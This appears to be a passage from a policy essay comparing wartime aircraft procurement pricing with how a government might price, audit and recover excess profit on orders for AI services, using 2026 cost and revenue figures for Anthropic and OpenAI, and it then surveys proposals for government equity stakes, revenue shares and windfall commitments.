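Basing the price on a forecast of falling costs would be risky for both sides. Suppose they had expected the cost to halve each year and agreed on $168.3 million, 10 percent above the expected cost. If the cost fell 9-fold a year, filling the order would cost the company about $89 million and it would make $79 million. If the cost fell by only 30 percent a year, the company would lose $19 million. The learning curve was a much better guide to aircraft costs, where a forecasting error of a few points changed the profit by a few percent.

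Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs, because competition can lower a price when the cost has not changed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its computing became more expensive over the same period. It was buying capacity on short commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A clause that only let the price fall, like one of the War Department's two clauses in 1942, would leave the developer to absorb such an increase.

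### Training and research

The $153 million covers only model serving. Most of a leading developer's computing goes into research and training new models, and the government would have to decide how much of that to pay for.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before it sells shares to the public.) Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts total computing and infrastructure spending at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9 billion, which would leave about $6.6 billion for research after the cost of serving customers. These conflicting figures imply that Anthropic spent $2.70 to $4.00 on research for each dollar it spent serving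 customers.

If the invented developer has the same ratios, the cost of the order looks like this:

| What counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Serving only | $153 million |
| Serving and a proportional share of research computing | $570 million to $770 million |
| Commercial sales the same computing could have supported | up to about $1 billion |

A 10 percent profit would be $15 million on the first definition and as much as $77 million on the second.

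The wartime rules let manufacturers count a reasonable share of continuing research as a cost. The share did not have to be precise, because research added little to the cost of a bomber. Research would make up most of an AI company's bill. The company could argue that without constant research it would soon have no model worth ordering. The government could reply that it had ordered this year's model and should not pay for the next one.

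The cost of a training run that finished before the order is harder to allocate. A trained model is a lasting asset, as the Tax Court held that Boeing's prototype jet was, so the natural method is to spread its cost over its use. If training cost $2 billion and the government accounts for 3 percent of the model's total use, the government's share of the cost is $60 million. But nobody knows the total use in advance. If commercial customers move to a newer model early and total use is half of what the company expected, the same government work makes up 6 percent of it, and the government's share of the cost doubles to $120 million.

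Failed experiments would probably count as ordinary spoiled work under the wartime rules. An inspector could recognize a badly drilled wing, but few government auditors could tell whether a failed training run was a sensible experiment. The people best able to judge would work for the company or its rivals.

### Computing contracts

A developer that rents its chips pays for them whether or not it uses them. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised minimum payments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft, about $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, over periods ending between 2033 and 2036, "regardless of actual usage."

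If some of that capacity is idle, a government order adds almost nothing to the company's costs. Under a cost-repayment contract, the company would still want to charge the full rental rate, and the government would then pay for capacity the company had bought by mistake. Aircraft makers had the same incentive to move shared overhead onto their fixed-fee work.

When capacity is short, the argument is reversed. Suppose the order needs 10 million hours of chip time, which costs $2 an hour under the company's long contracts and $4 on short notice. The company could say that the government's order came last and forced it to buy the $4 hours, for a total of $40 million. At the long-contract rate, the bill would be $20 million. The amounts at stake can be large. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026),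 a financial newsletter's reading of the revised prospectus.

A two-year order might also last longer than the capacity needed to fill it. Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month, but from early 2027 either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice.

Google and Amazon both sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in the company. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors cites press reports of OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, in which payments to Microsoft made up about 81 percent of the cost of revenue. If officials limited only the developer's profit, its supplier could charge more for computing and earn the profit instead. To cover subcontractors, as wartime renegotiation did, a law would have to apply to the largest technology companies in the country.

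### Pay in shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent. This excludes share pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The difference between the adjusted profit and the reported operating loss, minus the donation charge, implies roughly $1.1 billion of share pay.

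An engineer might receive shares worth $200,000 when the company grants them and $600,000 by the time the engineer can sell them. The company has paid no cash, and its other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the business. Auditors could count the company's cost as $200,000, $600,000 or nothing.

The wartime guidance on bonuses and high salaries offers little help with share pay. Refusing to reimburse any of it would push a developer to replace it with cash or pay for it out of its fee. If the government instead reimbursed the shares at their later value, its bill would rise with the company's stock price, which the government's own order might have raised.

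### Commercial sales given up

Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or about $6.80 per dollar spent. At that rate, a similar company that diverted $153 million worth of serving from customers could lose about $1 billion in sales. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every chip was busy, the company could not rent more, and the lost customers paid average prices.

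The wartime methods did not compensate companies for lost sales of this kind. The court allowed Lord Manufacturing only 10.5 percent above cost because there was no free market to supply a better figure. AI companies sell at published prices to thousands of customers, so a developer that the government compelled to work at cost plus 10 percent would have a much stronger claim to the market price. The current rules for priority orders under the Defense Production Act already come close to providing that price, since the company can charge what it charges other customers.

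Even the market price might leave out part of the loss. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so a business that has to wait a month while the company fills the government's order may move to a competitor. If the company instead took the computing from its research, it could keep its customers but would lose time on its next model. That delay would not appear in any year's sales, and nobody could price it reliably.

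### A profitable order at a company that reports a loss

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and still reported a loss. The size of the loss, and whether there was one at all, depends on the measure:

| July to September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Operating result | loss of $567 million |
| Operating result without share pay and the donation match | profit of about $2.5 billion |
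| Net result | loss of $23.3 billion |

Most of the net loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the liability grew as the company's value rose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

A profit cap or a renegotiation board can recover only a profit that the accounts show. Wartime boards separated government work from civilian sales, so a company that lost money overall could still show a profit on its government work, depending on how the boards divided the costs. Suppose 2 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or $340 million, had come from government work. If that work is also charged 2 percent of the company's $17.5 billion of operating expenses, it costs $350 million and loses about $10 million. If it is charged only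 the cost of serving, at the same share of revenue as in the first half, it costs about $50 million and makes about $290 million.

A board following the wartime law would probably reach something close to the first result, because that law counted tax-deductible expenses as costs, and those would include most research. A developer could then avoid refunds indefinitely by spending every surplus dollar on its next model. Wartime aircraft makers could not have done that on the same scale, because materials and engineers were scarce and the government controlled both.

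A cap with carry-forwards could do even worse. OpenAI's reported operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. If the aircraft rules of 1939 had covered its whole business, the company would have fallen about $22.5 billion short of its allowed profit, and it could have set that shortfall against excess profits over the next four years.

Measuring profit against capital would not solve the problem either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. At Britain's wartime basic rate of 7.5 percent, it could earn more than $10 billion a year before its profit counted as excessive, unless officials excluded the unspent money from its capital.

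Companies that are losing money would also fight harder over refunds. After tax credits, wartime companies lost only about 30 cents of each dollar they refunded, but an AI developer with no taxable profit would lose the full dollar.

Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. However, Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or that one side can terminate.

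These commitments do not belong in this year's costs, because the company will receive the computing later and can charge it against later sales. The company could argue that it needs today's profits to meet them, and signed contracts are firmer than the factory-conversion reserves that the wartime boards refused to count, but neither point changes when the costs fall. The figure is better used as a measure of risk, which the boards did take into account.

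### Countable aircraft and a changing service

By 1942 aircraft companies had few civilian customers to return to, but about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. A developer that dislikes the government's terms can therefore refuse them and keep growing, as aircraft makers with British orders did in 1940. The commercial market also helps the government, because it gives officials prices to compare.

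The government can offer guaranteed sales in return. Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract in June 2026, a little over 1 percent of the spending it has since disclosed. It has been giving businesses lower prices for signing non-cancellable multi-year deals with fixed minimums. A two-year government order is a deal of that kind, so the government could reasonably ask for a similar discount without using any special power.

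Delivery is harder to check for an AI service than for aircraft. An inspector could count 400 bombers, test-fly them and compare them with the drawings. An AI developer can change its model at any time, and it can cut costs by using less computing per request. If that saves $10 million under a fixed price, the company keeps the $10 million and the agencies get worse answers. The reward for saving that made fixed prices attractive for aircraft would also reward poor service, unless the contract set a performance standard and someone tested the service regularly. Reimbursing the company's costs and adding a fixed fee removes this incentive, but the costs must then be audited.

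A new version of a model may need three times as many tokens to do the same task, or a third as many, so a price per token can rise or fall without any change in the work done. A price per completed task would be fairer, but the two sides would have to agree on when a task was complete.

### Government shareholdings

The main proposals of 2026 would give the public a share of the companies' value rather than limit their profit on government work. This avoids the problem of reported losses, because shares can gain value while a company loses money, as Anthropic's convertible notes did. None of the proposals would set a price for work the government orders.

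Senator Bernie Sanders has the most far-reaching plan. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), his bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give the government half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the sovereign wealth fund. Sanders wants the voting shares to let the public stop harmful developments. A government with half the votes would be close to managing the company itself, so the plan would go beyond the directed work that aircraft makers did.

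The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the shares' average market value each year, but the fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. If a company is worth $1 trillion, the fund's half is worth $500 billion, and Congress could spend $25 billion a year. To provide that, the company would have to pay about $50 billion in dividends to all its shareholders. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

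OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a much smaller plan, in which the leading AI companies would give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic was staying out of the plan for companies to donate shares.

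Government shareholding is no longer unusual in the United States. CBS News published *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* on December 1, after a report that Trump had raised the idea of investing in the chipmaker Nvidia. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend such holdings and argue that critics overlook their civic benefits.

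The most common objection to a government stake is the conflict of interest. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises it about OpenAI's plan. When officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the government did not own shares that could fall as a result. If it owned part of an AI company, it might hesitate to act against that company, or might act more readily against one in which it had no stake.

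Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain both control of the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund for bailouts, but that only partly answers the objection, because a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies are seeking this protection, and that they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits.

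A small shareholding would also recover little of an excessive price. If the government overpays a company by $100 million and owns 5 percent of it, the government's shares gain at most $5 million in value. Even a 50 percent stake would recover only $50 million, and the private shareholders would keep the rest.

### Revenue shares and windfall commitments

A share of revenue is much easier to collect than a share of profit, because nobody has to decide what counts as a cost. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China. Critics called this a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

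A 5 percent share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised about $850 million, while a tax on its operating profit would have raised nothing because the company had an operating loss. But the revenue share would also have more than doubled that loss. A revenue share takes the same amount from companies with equal revenue regardless of their margins, which was the War and Navy Departments' complaint about flat rates. When the government is the customer, a revenue share is only a discount. If the government pays $264 million for the hypothetical order and takes back 10 percent, it has paid $237.6 million, and a company that expects this can raise its price beforehand.

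In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall commitment, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a very large share of the world economy, such as 1 percent. Companies might sign because the promise costs them almost nothing today. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so a 1 percent threshold would be more than $1 trillion, about 15 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company could therefore overcharge the government for years without coming near the threshold.

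Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, before any investor had reached the limit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxes instead. He wrote in June that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. A tax on company profits would collect nothing from a developer that spends everything it earns on research, but a capital gains tax would apply to investors who sell its shares at a profit, even in a year when the company reports a loss.
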